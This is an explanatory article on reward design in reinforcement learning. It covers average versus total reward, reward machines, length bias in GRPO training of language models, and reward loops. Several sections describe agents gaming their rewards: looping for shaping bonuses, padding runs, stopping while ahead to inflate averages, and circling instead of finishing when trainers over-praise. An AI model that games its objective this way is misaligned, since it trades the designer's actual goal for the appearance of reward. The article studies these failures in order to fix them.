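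Suppose we set the rewards by hand, so that driving has a reward of 0 and the round trip to the station has a total reward of $x$. Visiting once and never visiting both have a gain of 0 for any $x$, while shuttling back and forth has a gain of $x/2$. If $x$ is positive, the car shuttles for ever, and if it is zero or negative, going to the station never increases the gain.

The proof is compatible with a gain-maximising car visiting the station once. If every reward is 0, for example, one visit is optimal, but so is every other behaviour. However, no reward covered by the proof can make the car's choice depend on whether it has done the task.

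### Paying for every step after success

One fix is to reward the agent on every step after it reaches the goal, instead of only once. Suppose the goal state is absorbing and gives a reward of 1 per step, and everything else gives 0. If the agent reaches the goal, its average reward approaches 1, however long it took to get there. If it never does, its average is 0. The expected long-run average, or gain, therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal.

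The same payment would make the total reward infinite for any agent that arrives. Brafman and colleagues' basic construction had this fault under total reward, because a courier that had delivered once kept collecting its prize at every step. The long-run average needs the endless payment, since a single payment would average out to zero.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that long-run average reward works whatever the transition probabilities are, and that discounted reward does not. For any discounted reward and any fixed $\gamma$, there are transition probabilities that make the agent prefer a quick action that may fail to a slow one that is certain to succeed eventually. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the agent receives a single reward of 1 on arrival. An action that can be tried only once and succeeds immediately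 with probability 0.9 is worth 0.9. Repeating an action that succeeds with probability 0.001 per try is certain to work eventually, but it is worth only about 0.09 because it takes 1,000 tries on average, so the discounted agent prefers the first action. An agent that maximises long-run average reward would choose the second, because it is certain to succeed.

This also shows a drawback of the repair. The agent would still choose a certain success that took a billion tries over a gamble that succeeded 999 times in 1,000. Kolobov and colleagues also put the probability of success first, but they then used cost to break ties, which the gain does not do.

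The payment also has to exceed whatever else the agent can earn. If the courier can sort for 0.5 per step and has only a 0.4 chance of completing the delivery, the attempt has a gain of 0.4 and sorting is better. (This assumes that a failed attempt leaves it earning nothing.)

### Rewards with a memory

The car's task also needs memory, because the car's state on the road is the same before and after a visit. A reward machine is a small finite memory that runs alongside the agent and can record whether the visit has happened. It updates its own state after each transition, and the reward depends on both that state and the transition.

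For the petrol station, the memory only has to record whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one and 0 otherwise, so the gain is 1 if the car goes once and 0 if it never goes or goes more than once. For reaching a goal, Alur and colleagues use a machine with two memory states. It gives 0 per step before the agent first reaches the goal and 1 per step from then on. The goal need not be absorbing, because the memory state still records the visit after the agent has left. Swapping the two rewards produces a machine for safety, which gives 1 per step until the agent first enters a forbidden state.

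Alur and colleagues left open whether suitable machines exist for more complicated conditions. Le and colleagues proved that they do for all ω-regular objectives, which are conditions on endless runs that a finite automaton can check, such as "reach A eventually", "never enter B" or "return to C again and again".

The agent can collect reward without satisfying the condition if it receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in a region where it could go on satisfying the condition forever. Suppose a guard has to keep returning to the second of two rooms but can also stay in the first. Both rooms belong to the region, so a guard that never leaves the first room receives a reward of 1 at every step.

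Le and colleagues therefore have the machine fix one routine that satisfies the condition, with a single prescribed action in each state. Once the agent has reached a state covered by a routine, it receives reward only while following that routine. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records the transitions seen so far and revises the routine when a new transition appears. Le and colleagues prove that no policy's gain exceeds its probability of success, and that the best gain equals the best probability. A policy whose gain is within 0.01 of the best therefore has a success probability within 0.01 of the best.

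This works only if the memory receives enough information. Alur and colleagues prove that a machine fails for the condition "again and again" if the designer builds it without reference to the particular states and actions and its only input is whether the required event has just happened. An event that keeps occurring forever, but very rarely, gives almost the same average as one that never occurs. A gamble that produces the event at every step but sometimes fails altogether can then have a higher gain than a policy that is certain to satisfy the condition.

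The machine in Le and colleagues' general construction can be exponentially large, because it may have to store any set of transitions. Their learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy, setting $\gamma$ to $1-1/k$ in round $k$. From some round onwards its policies have the best possible gain, but no bound on that round holds for all environments. A finite delay also doesn't lower the gain, so a car that puts off its one visit for a million steps still has a gain of 1.

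The petrol-station machine creates a further difficulty for an agent that learns during one uninterrupted run. After a second visit the count can never return to one, so the agent can't try again. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by restricting the objectives to those that can still be met after any finite stretch of behaviour. Its reward machines let the agent recover from any situation, provided that the environment does too. "From some point on, exactly one visit" qualifies because mistakes before that point don't count, but "exactly one visit" does not. In the paper's experiments without resets, the method reliably found optimal policies where earlier methods failed.

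Kazemi and colleagues can also maximise an ordinary average reward as a second objective, among the policies that satisfy the condition. This gives the task priority over the side activity, but a condition such as "deliver parcels again and again" does not specify how often. If sorting gives more reward per step than delivering, a courier can sort for longer and longer between deliveries. It then still delivers infinitely many parcels, but has the same average reward as a courier that only sorts.

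### Work that comes back

These repairs all add something to make a single event count. When the work recurs, the long-run average needs no such addition. Naik and colleagues give the examples of routing internet packets, managing warehouse stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. Mahadevan's examples include a printer and a mailroom robot. In such jobs no single packet or letter matters much, and the designer wants a good rate of work.

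Naik and colleagues argue that the start of a continuing task deserves no special weight, since the agent may never return to it. Long-run average reward gives the start no weight, so it is unsuitable for the courier with one parcel, whose whole task lies at the start.

They also object to discounting in continuing tasks. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 at the end of a five-step loop. If the left loop also takes five steps, going right earns 0.4 per step and going left earns 0.2, but an agent with a discount factor below about 0.84 always goes left. A higher factor fixes this example, but the factor needed depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the designer may not know.

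Naik and colleagues' main objection to discounting concerns agents that cannot represent every policy, as practical agents usually can't. An optimal discounted policy is normally defined as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Among the policies a limited agent can represent, there may be no such policy, because one may do better from some states and another from others. The gain gives each policy a single number, so there is always a best one. Policies could also be ranked by their discounted reward from the starting state, but Naik and colleagues reject this because it gives too much weight to the beginning of an endless task.

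Suppose now that the courier finds a new parcel waiting each time it delivers one. Each delivery takes five actions and earns 5, so the gain is 1. Waiting lowers the gain, since a cycle with $w$ waits earns $5/(5+w)$ per action. Sorting also lowers it, because sorting earns 0.5 per action and delivering earns 1. The courier therefore delivers promptly, even though the rewards are the same as before.

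This protection fails if each round of sorting earns a reward of 1.2. A cycle with $k$ rounds of sorting then earns $(5+1.2k)/(5+k)$ per action, which rises towards 1.2 as $k$ grows, so the best policy is to sort for ever.

### The price of a step

*Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) gives an example in which the best strategy depends on whether the task is repeated. Each game gives a reward of 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, while a fast one wins 60% of the time and takes 10 moves on average. The cautious strategy is better for a single game, with an expected reward of 1 against 0.2. Over a long series of games, the fast strategy is better because it averages 0.02 per move, against 0.01 for the cautious one.

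An equation connects the two answers. Let $R_\pi$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ over one cycle of work, such as one game or one parcel, and let $T_\pi$ be the expected time the cycle takes. The best long-run rate is the number $r$ for which

$$\max_\pi\left(R_\pi-r\,T_\pi\right)=0.$$

Suppose we subtract $r$ from the agent's reward for every unit of time, and the agent maximises its total reward over one cycle. That maximum is zero when $r$ equals the best achievable long-run average reward.

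To prove this, let $r$ be the highest ratio $R_\pi/T_\pi$ that any policy achieves. The policy that achieves it has $R_\pi-r\,T_\pi=0$. If this difference were positive for another policy, that policy's ratio would be greater than $r$, which is impossible. The proof requires every cycle to end and take a positive amount of time on average.

In the game, subtracting 0.02 per move leaves the fast strategy with $0.2-0.2=0$ and the cautious one with $1-2=-1$. Subtracting 0.01 per move is too little, because the fast strategy still has 0.1 left. The repeating courier is left with zero when 1 is subtracted per action, and a round of sorting with a reward of 0.5 is then worth $0.5-1=-0.5$.

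The equation turns a problem about averages into a stochastic shortest path problem of the kind Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis analysed. The method is to pick a state to which the agent always returns and split it in two, so that one copy starts a cycle and the other is its goal. Uribe Muriel and colleagues then fix a charge, solve the resulting total-reward problem with any standard method, and adjust the charge until the best total is zero. They tested this on a queue with ten servers, where customers pay 8, 4, 2 or 1 and the agent decides whom to admit. The learned policy differed from the optimal one in a single state.

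The charge plays the same role as the step cost that a designer adds to discourage waiting, except that the work itself determines its size. This suggests that the step cost for a task done only once should equal what the agent's time is worth elsewhere. If the courier could earn 0.5 per action on other jobs after the delivery, it gives up 2.5 in earnings over the five actions, and delivering is still worth $5-2.5=2.5$. If its time has no other use, the charge is zero and total reward is the right measure.

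Because $R_\pi$ and $T_\pi$ are separate expectations, their ratio is not the expected single-run average.

Researchers are still studying how to estimate a reward rate when actions take different amounts of time. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging the rates of individual actions with a modified harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is the right way to average speeds over equal distances. For example, someone who travels one kilometre at 20 km/h and another at 40 km/h averages about 26.7 km/h. The paper reports better results than existing algorithms when rewards and durations drift over time, including in a Bitcoin trading test. But the harmonic mean can differ from reward per unit of time when the rewards differ. If an agent does two one-hour jobs with rewards of 10 and 1, its average reward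 is 5.5 per hour, while the harmonic mean of the two rates is about 1.8.

### Learning from one long run

Average reward has attracted less theoretical work than discounting. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to estimate the values of states from experience. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026), existing guarantees for its average-reward version come with caveats that the discounted version does not need. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (Blaser, Wang and Zhang, 2026) removes one of these caveats. Earlier proofs required the size of each learning step to depend on how often the agent had visited the state being updated, but practitioners do not set step sizes this way. The new proof works with ordinary, steadily shrinking steps when the agent learns about the policy it is following.

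Tasks with more than one possible ending are even harder. If a run can end for good in either success or failure, the gain depends on where the agent ends up, so a single number no longer describes the whole environment. Such models are called multichain, and most average-reward algorithms assume that they do not occur. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) addresses them by breaking the problem into a hierarchy of parts.

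In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested four common algorithms on five simulated robot tasks that never reset. The algorithms often did badly, and in three of the tasks none of them learned a reasonable policy in most runs. One robot that was supposed to stand up stayed stuck in a small range of poor positions. Occasional random resets improved the results overall, partly because they moved robots out of such positions.

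They also tested the effect of adding the same constant to every reward. In an episodic task, this favours longer runs. (Adding 1 to each of the courier's rewards would give it a reward of 1 for every wait.) In a continuing task, it raises every policy's gain equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it still made the algorithms learn much worse. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward largely solved this problem.

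In another set of tasks, simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible, and each fall or flip brought a penalty of 10 and returned the robot to its starting position. Wan and colleagues trained the same algorithms on an episodic version, in which a fall ended the run, and on a continuing version, in which the rewards after the fall also counted. When they tested both sets of agents on the continuing version, those trained on it received more reward because they took actions that brought higher rewards despite causing more frequent falls.

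## Average reward over a single run: padding and early stopping

Unlike the long-run average reward, the single-run average gives weight to a task that the agent does only once. Its weakness is that the agent often controls both the total reward and the number of actions in the run. The agent can raise its score by earning more reward, but also by adding actions that carry little penalty or by ending the run while the average is high.

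### When an extra action pays

Suppose a run has a total reward of $R$ over $T$ actions, and the agent considers one more action with a reward of $r$. The average changes by

$$\frac{R+r}{T+1}-\frac{R}{T}=\frac{r-R/T}{T+1}.$$

This is positive exactly when $r$ is greater than $R/T$, so an extra action raises the average exactly when its reward is greater than the current average. Similarly, a student with an average mark of 70 can raise it only with a new mark above 70. The rule also holds for a block of actions, which raises the average if the block's own average is higher.

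The courier's delivery earns 5 over five actions, an average of 1. The table shows what happens when the courier first adds five other actions.

| Behaviour | Total reward | Actions | Single-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Wait five times, then deliver | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Sort five times at 0.5 each, then deliver | 7.5 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Sort five times at 2 each, then deliver | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |

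Waiting at zero reward lowers the average here but does not change the total. Sorting for a reward of 0.5 also lowers the average, although it raises the total. An agent that maximises its single-run average therefore skips small side rewards that an agent maximising total reward would collect.

This protection ends once the reward for sorting is more than 1 per round. If the reward is 2, each extra round raises the average towards 2, so the courier puts off the delivery for as long as it can. If it has a stop action, it never delivers, because sorting once and stopping averages 2, and any run that includes the delivery averages less.

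The rule also makes the agent skip useful work. Suppose a second parcel is waiting, and delivering it would take five more actions and earn 3. Delivering both parcels raises the total from 5 to 8 but lowers the average from 1 to 0.8, so a courier that can stop after the first parcel will leave the second one behind, just as it would skip a low-reward side activity.

### Diluting a loss

If the average is negative, waiting at zero reward raises it. Suppose the prize for the delivery is 2 instead of 10. The rewards are then −1, −1, −1, −1 and +1, which total −3, or −0.6 per action. Adding five waits raises the average to −0.3, and adding 95 raises it to −0.03, while the total stays at −3. A courier whose run ends only with a delivery can therefore keep improving its average by waiting longer.

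Under total reward, the usual remedy for unpenalised waiting is a penalty on every step. Under the single-run average, a penalty that applies equally to every action has no effect on behaviour, because subtracting $\delta$ from every reward lowers the average of every run by exactly $\delta$ and leaves their ranking unchanged. The designer has to penalise waiting more than the other actions. In this example, a wait lowers the average only if its penalty is greater than 0.6.

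Chance adds a further distortion, because a short lucky run can have a very high average while a long unlucky one can only sink so far. The lock described earlier opens with probability $p$ per try, each try costs 1, and opening it pays 10. If it opens at the first try, the average is 9. If it takes a thousand tries, the average is −0.99. For an agent that tries until the lock opens, the expected single-run average is

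$$\frac{10\,p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}-1.$$

At $p=0.05$ the expected single-run average is about 0.6, although the expected total is −10. If not trying scores 0, an agent that maximises total reward won't try, but one that maximises its single-run average will.

At $p=0.02$ the expected average is about −0.2, so neither agent should start. But if the second agent has already failed once, its average is −1, and opening the lock at any later point would raise it. The agent therefore never gives up, even though by its own measure it should not have started. This conflict did not arise under total reward, because past tries did not affect whether another try was worthwhile.

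### Stopping while ahead

An agent with a stop action can also exploit luck directly. Hernández-Orallo's *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* describes this problem for tests that compare agents of very different speeds. Each test has a set length, which the agents do not know in advance, and an agent can act at any speed.

An average per action is attractive in such a test because it can favor accuracy over the number of attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a slow student gets four out of five exercises right, while a fast one guesses at 5,000 and gets 50 right. The guesser has the higher total, but the slow student has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.01. However, a student who guesses until an answer is right and then stops also gets a good average.

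A fair game shows how much this is worth. Each play pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so no skill is involved. The agent plays once and stops if it wins, with an average of 1. If it loses, it plays on until its wins and losses are equal, which in a fair game happens sooner or later with probability one, and then stops with an average of 0. Its expected average is

$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0=0.5.$$

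The agent can do slightly better by continuing until it is ahead. Half the time it is ahead after one play, with an average of 1. One time in eight it loses, wins and wins again, for an average of 1/3. Weighting the average for each possible length by its probability and summing gives an expected average of $\pi/2-1$, or about 0.57. Hernández-Orallo gives 0.58 as the expected reward in such a game, a figure from the mathematics of optimal stopping.

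These results assume that the agent has time for as many plays as it needs, but the trick works in short runs too. Suppose the agent can play at most three times. It stops after a win on the first play. If it loses the first and wins the second, it stops with an average of 0. If it loses both, it plays a third time and ends with an average of −1/3 or −1. Its expected average is

$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac14\times0+\tfrac14\times\left(-\tfrac23\right)=\tfrac13.$$

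The expected total of the same strategy is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$. Its expected average is positive because the average divides wins by a small number of steps and losses by a larger one.

An agent can sometimes raise its expected total reward by choosing when to stop. Suppose the first play is random and the second always gives the opposite result. An agent that stops after a win and continues after a loss has an expected total of 0.5, because it can predict the second result. In the fair game with three plays, no stopping rule can raise the expected total above 0.

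### A corrected average

Hernández-Orallo proposes a modified average that counts fewer rewards the longer an agent has been idle. If the agent has taken $n$ actions, the last of them at time $t_n$, and the test ends at time $\tau$, the new measure averages only the first

$$n^*=\left\lfloor n\,\frac{t_n}{\tau}\right\rfloor$$

rewards, where the brackets mean rounding down.

For example, suppose an agent plays the fair game once per second, loses twice, wins three times and stops. Its ordinary average is 0.2, however long the test goes on. If the test ends after ten seconds, the new measure counts only the first $5\times5/10=2.5$ rewards, rounded down to two. It drops the latest rewards first, so it leaves out the three wins that made the agent stop. The two rewards it counts are both losses, so the score is −1.

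The proofs cover environments in which an agent that acts at random and at a constant speed has an expected total reward of 0 at every moment. In these environments, an agent that stops for good without knowing when the test ends cannot keep a positive score as the test gets longer. In the limit, a random agent scores 0 whatever stopping rule it uses.

Slowing down is harder to prevent than stopping. An agent can still gain by delaying its next action when its present score is higher than the score it expects afterwards. Hernández-Orallo proves that no way of timing actions is best in all the environments covered. This makes good timing hard to find, but he concludes that a measure can only reduce the effect of timing. The new measure has 11 of the 12 desirable properties on which he compares payoff functions, and lacks only robustness to such delays. It can also penalise an agent that is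 working rather than stalling. If each decision takes as long as all the previous ones together, about half of the rewards no longer count just before each new action.

The measure is unsuitable for a task that has an end. Suppose the courier delivers its parcel in five seconds, taking one action per second, and then has nothing left to do. If the test ends on delivery, the courier scores 1. If the test ends one second later, $n^*$ is 4, the prize is no longer counted, and the courier scores −1. Hernández-Orallo designed the measure to evaluate agents that always have something more to do, for which stopping is a sign of opportunism.

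For a single task, a simpler correction is to divide by a fixed number, such as the maximum number of actions allowed. The score is then proportional to the total reward, and an agent can't raise it by padding or stopping early to change the divisor. Hernández-Orallo rejects a fixed number of actions for tests of agents with unknown speed, because such a test might last milliseconds or years. Speed is less of an obstacle in training language models, where researchers have adopted a fixed divisor for a closely related problem.

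### Answer length in language-model training

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token. The run ends when the model produces an end marker, which is a stop action, or the answer reaches the maximum length. When the model is trained on math problems, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

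Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer receives a signal that depends on how its reward $R_i$ compares with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If half the answers are correct, the correct ones have a signal of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. Leaving aside a safeguard against large changes, the update is

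$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t}),$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the change to the model that makes its $t$-th token more likely.

Dividing by $|o_i|$ spreads the signal over the whole answer. A wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens receives only 0.001. Similarly, a short correct answer receives more encouragement per token than a long one. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong.

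GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward before dividing by the answer's length, so the division changes how strongly each answer affects the update. This resembles the courier who dilutes a loss by waiting, but GRPO does not maximise an average reward in the MDP sense, because that long-run average applies to endless runs and these runs end. GRPO also does not simply maximise the single-run average of the reward. Under that objective, a wrong answer would score 0 at any length, and the model would gain nothing by making it longer.

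The two operations interact. Without the division, subtracting the mean leaves the expected update unchanged, apart from a constant factor. It amounts to a push against every answer in proportion to its probability, and since the probabilities must add up to one, these pushes cancel on average. After the division, the push is stronger against short answers than long ones, so it no longer cancels. If $b$ is the group's mean, held fixed during the update, the expected update (again up to a constant factor) increases

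$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{|o|}\right]-b\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\right].$$

The first term favours short correct answers, and the second favours long answers whether or not they are correct. For a single update, this is a single-run average of the reward minus $b$, where $b$ changes with the question and as the model improves.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that all policy-gradient methods for language models, including GRPO, aim to maximise the expected total reward of a run. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues find mismatches between that aim and the updates GRPO-style methods make. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the whole answer is effectively one action, since only the finished answer earns a reward.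 If so, the total and average reward would be the same, and the number of tokens would not belong in the objective.

### Removing the division

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a correction by Liu, Chen and colleagues, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by the length of the answer. They derive the update from expected total reward and show that it contains no division by length. They also remove the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

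They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method whose published formula does not contain it. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In pretraining, every sequence is packed to the same length, so dividing by the length is dividing by a constant.

Another method, DAPO, divides by the number of tokens in the whole group. For a group with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and a maximum length of 4,000, the three rules give these weights per token, before multiplying by the signal and leaving out the factor $1/G$:

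| Method | Divisor | Weight per token, 100-token answer | Weight per token, 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Length of the answer | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| DAPO | Tokens in the group (1,100) | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Dr. GRPO | Constant (4,000) | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

The absolute size of the weights matters little, because a designer can offset it by adjusting the size of the learning steps. Giving tokens in short and long answers the same weight matters more. DAPO weights all tokens within a group equally, but tokens still count for less in groups whose answers are long. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both corrections as partial and heuristic, and proposes letting the model learn how to weight the tokens.

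Practitioners disagree about which rule is biased. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends averaging within each answer first, as GRPO does, if answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. It argues that otherwise a long answer has more influence on the update than a short one. The long answer does have more influence as a whole, but maximising expected total reward requires this, because a long answer consists of more choices. The guide also says that the token-level average spreads the penalty thinly over long wrong answers, but the table shows that this happens under the rule the guide recommends.

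### How large the effect is

The question attracted attention because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose answers became steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the division by length may partly explain the growth. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, answers became longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five sets of test problems, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower.

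Samineni and colleagues trained the same small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. This did not happen when the model learned only from its correct answers, which suggests that learning from wrong answers caused the growth. But the comparison changed which answers the model learned from rather than the divisor, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of the division.

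Some of the differences measured in 2026 are very small. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to a set of school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, an increase of 5%. Correct answers stayed at 212. The sample was only 100 problems, and the training was at an early stage. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that penalises long wrong answers more strongly. Wrong answers averaged 748 tokens under GRPO and 739 under the variant in one test, and 781 and 759 in another.

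Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that the effect depends on the model. With GRPO's averaging, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained unstably, and its wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. A second model, which had already learned to write long solutions by imitating a stronger model, trained stably. They attribute the difference to the first model's answers to the same question varying far more in length, with a standard deviation of 1.10 times the mean, compared with 0.45 for the second model. Dividing by length changes the answers' relative weights only if their lengths differ.

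This fits an earlier result in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from the same imitation-trained model and trained it on only correct answers or only wrong answers, with and without the division by length. Removing the division changed scores on two mathematics competitions by less than two percentage points, mostly downwards. They measured accuracy rather than length, so wrong answers may still have become shorter.

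There is also reason to expect a small effect on average length, because the signals within a group add up to zero. The push towards shorter correct answers therefore has the same weight as the push towards longer wrong answers. If both kinds of answer have similar lengths, the two pushes roughly cancel for any change that lengthens all answers alike. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, call the impact on GRPO "not very significant" for this reason. They found a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that discards more of the signal from wrong answers than from correct ones, so the push towards shorter answers dominates. When they corrected GSPO by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length, average answers grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in one model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in another, and accuracy improved. Dividing by length can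 therefore make answers too short as well as too long.

Answers can also become longer without this division. *Cliff* (2026) estimates the pressure on length as how strongly an update encourages ordinary tokens, which continue the answer, minus how strongly it encourages end markers. If every token has the same weight, this estimate is proportional to the average length of correct answers minus that of wrong answers. Training then lengthens answers only if the correct ones are already longer on average, as they may well be on hard problems.

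The same count helps explain what the division does in a group with one correct answer of 100 tokens and a signal of +1, and one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and a signal of −1. Without the division, the count is $98-998=-900$ out of a combined weight of 1,100, which is strong pressure to write less. With the division, it is $0.98-0.998=-0.018$ out of a combined weight of 2. On this rough measure, the division in GRPO removes nearly all the pressure to write shorter answers in such a group, though it does not actively push the model to write more.

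An experiment by Nohara and colleagues shows why that pressure matters. They tried to reproduce a method that shortens answers by training only on the 8 shortest of every 16 answers, but the answers became longer than without the method. They suspect this happened because the method left the model's long wrong answers out of training, so the model was never penalized for them.

Removing the bias also does not ensure that answers are a good length. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's token weights. Its answers to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and 19.5% were correct. When they added a length penalty, the best version averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. On the harder 2025 problems, accuracy rose with length across the whole range they tested.

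## Loops that earn more than finishing

Maximizing total reward makes an agent finish only if no loop gives a positive total reward. If the courier gets a reward of $s=0.5$ for each round of sorting, its total for $k$ rounds and a delivery is $5+0.5k$. This total has no upper limit as $k$ grows, so a courier that sorts forever earns more than any courier that delivers.

A larger prize doesn't help. If the prize is $P$ instead of 10, the total is $P-5+0.5k$. Raising $P$, even to a million, adds the same amount to every run that ends in a delivery, so sorting once more before delivering still earns more than delivering now.

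A deadline makes the courier deliver, but not promptly. If every run ends after at most 100 actions, sorting throughout earns a total of 50, while sorting 95 times and then delivering earns 52.5, so the courier delivers only in its last five actions.

A penalty on every step removes the incentive to loop if it is larger than the loop's average reward per step. Subtracting 0.6 from the reward of every action leaves sorting at −0.1 and an immediate delivery at 2. To choose the penalty, however, the designer has to know the highest average reward per step that any loop gives, and the loops that cause trouble are usually ones nobody anticipated.

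### Bonuses for progress

Many positive loops come from rewards that a designer adds to help the agent learn. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so designers often reward signs of progress too.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the start. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and each metre nearer earns a reward of 1. Riding straight there earns 1,000. A lap of a circle 40 metres across takes the bicycle about 40 metres nearer, which earns 40, and then 40 metres back, which incurs no penalty. After 25 laps, the agent has earned as much as it would have by riding to the goal, and each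 further lap earns more.

A robot footballer had a similar problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, report that its developers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in football. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. (The boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* also went round in circles.)

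One way to avoid such loops is to reward only events that can't happen twice. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* studies subgoals that an agent can visit only once per run. In Pac-Man, for example, a piece of food is gone once the player has eaten it. The paper reports that the agent played better with a reward for eating food. With a reward for surviving, it concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. One-time rewards can still lead an agent into a detour, but their total is limited, so a large enough reward for finishing will exceed it.

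### Trainers who praise more than they punish

Positive loops can also arise when a person gives the rewards. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents whose only rewards came from a human trainer. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A program learns from these key presses to predict how the trainer would reward each action in each state. The agent's objective is to collect this predicted reward, while the trainer wants it to reach a goal.

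People tend to give more praise than punishment. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8% of reward instances were positive. Even in the first quarter of the training session, when the agent generally performed worst, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive rewards than negative. Knox and Stone also examined data from 27 people who had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had taught one to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

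If a trainer is this generous, some loop will probably have a positive total reward. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. Without discounting, an agent that finds such a loop should never go to the goal, because the praise stops once it arrives.

Knox and Stone first tested this with the 19 trainers of the simulated car. In this task, called mountain car, the car has to accelerate back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fixed each trainer's predicted rewards and trained new agents on them with 15 different discount factors, from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, which means no discounting, all 19 trainer models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 attempts. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 did.

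For all 19 models, agents collected more predicted reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, although they did the task worse, so poor learning does not explain these failures. Without discounting, agents often performed well at first and then got worse as they learned. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models, and in all five cases the agents were going in circles.

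A weakness of this test was that the trainers had originally taught an agent that maximized only immediate reward (a discount factor of 0), and they might have behaved differently with one that also counted future reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test. The task was to guide a simulated robot to water through a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The analysis included 42 trainers, recruited online and divided among discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1.

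Again, performance fell as the discount factor rose. The share of robots that reached the water all five times differed statistically significantly between discount factors of 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1, but not between 0 and 0.7. Within each group, the trainers whose robots never reached the water had given a higher ratio of praise to punishment than those whose robots did.

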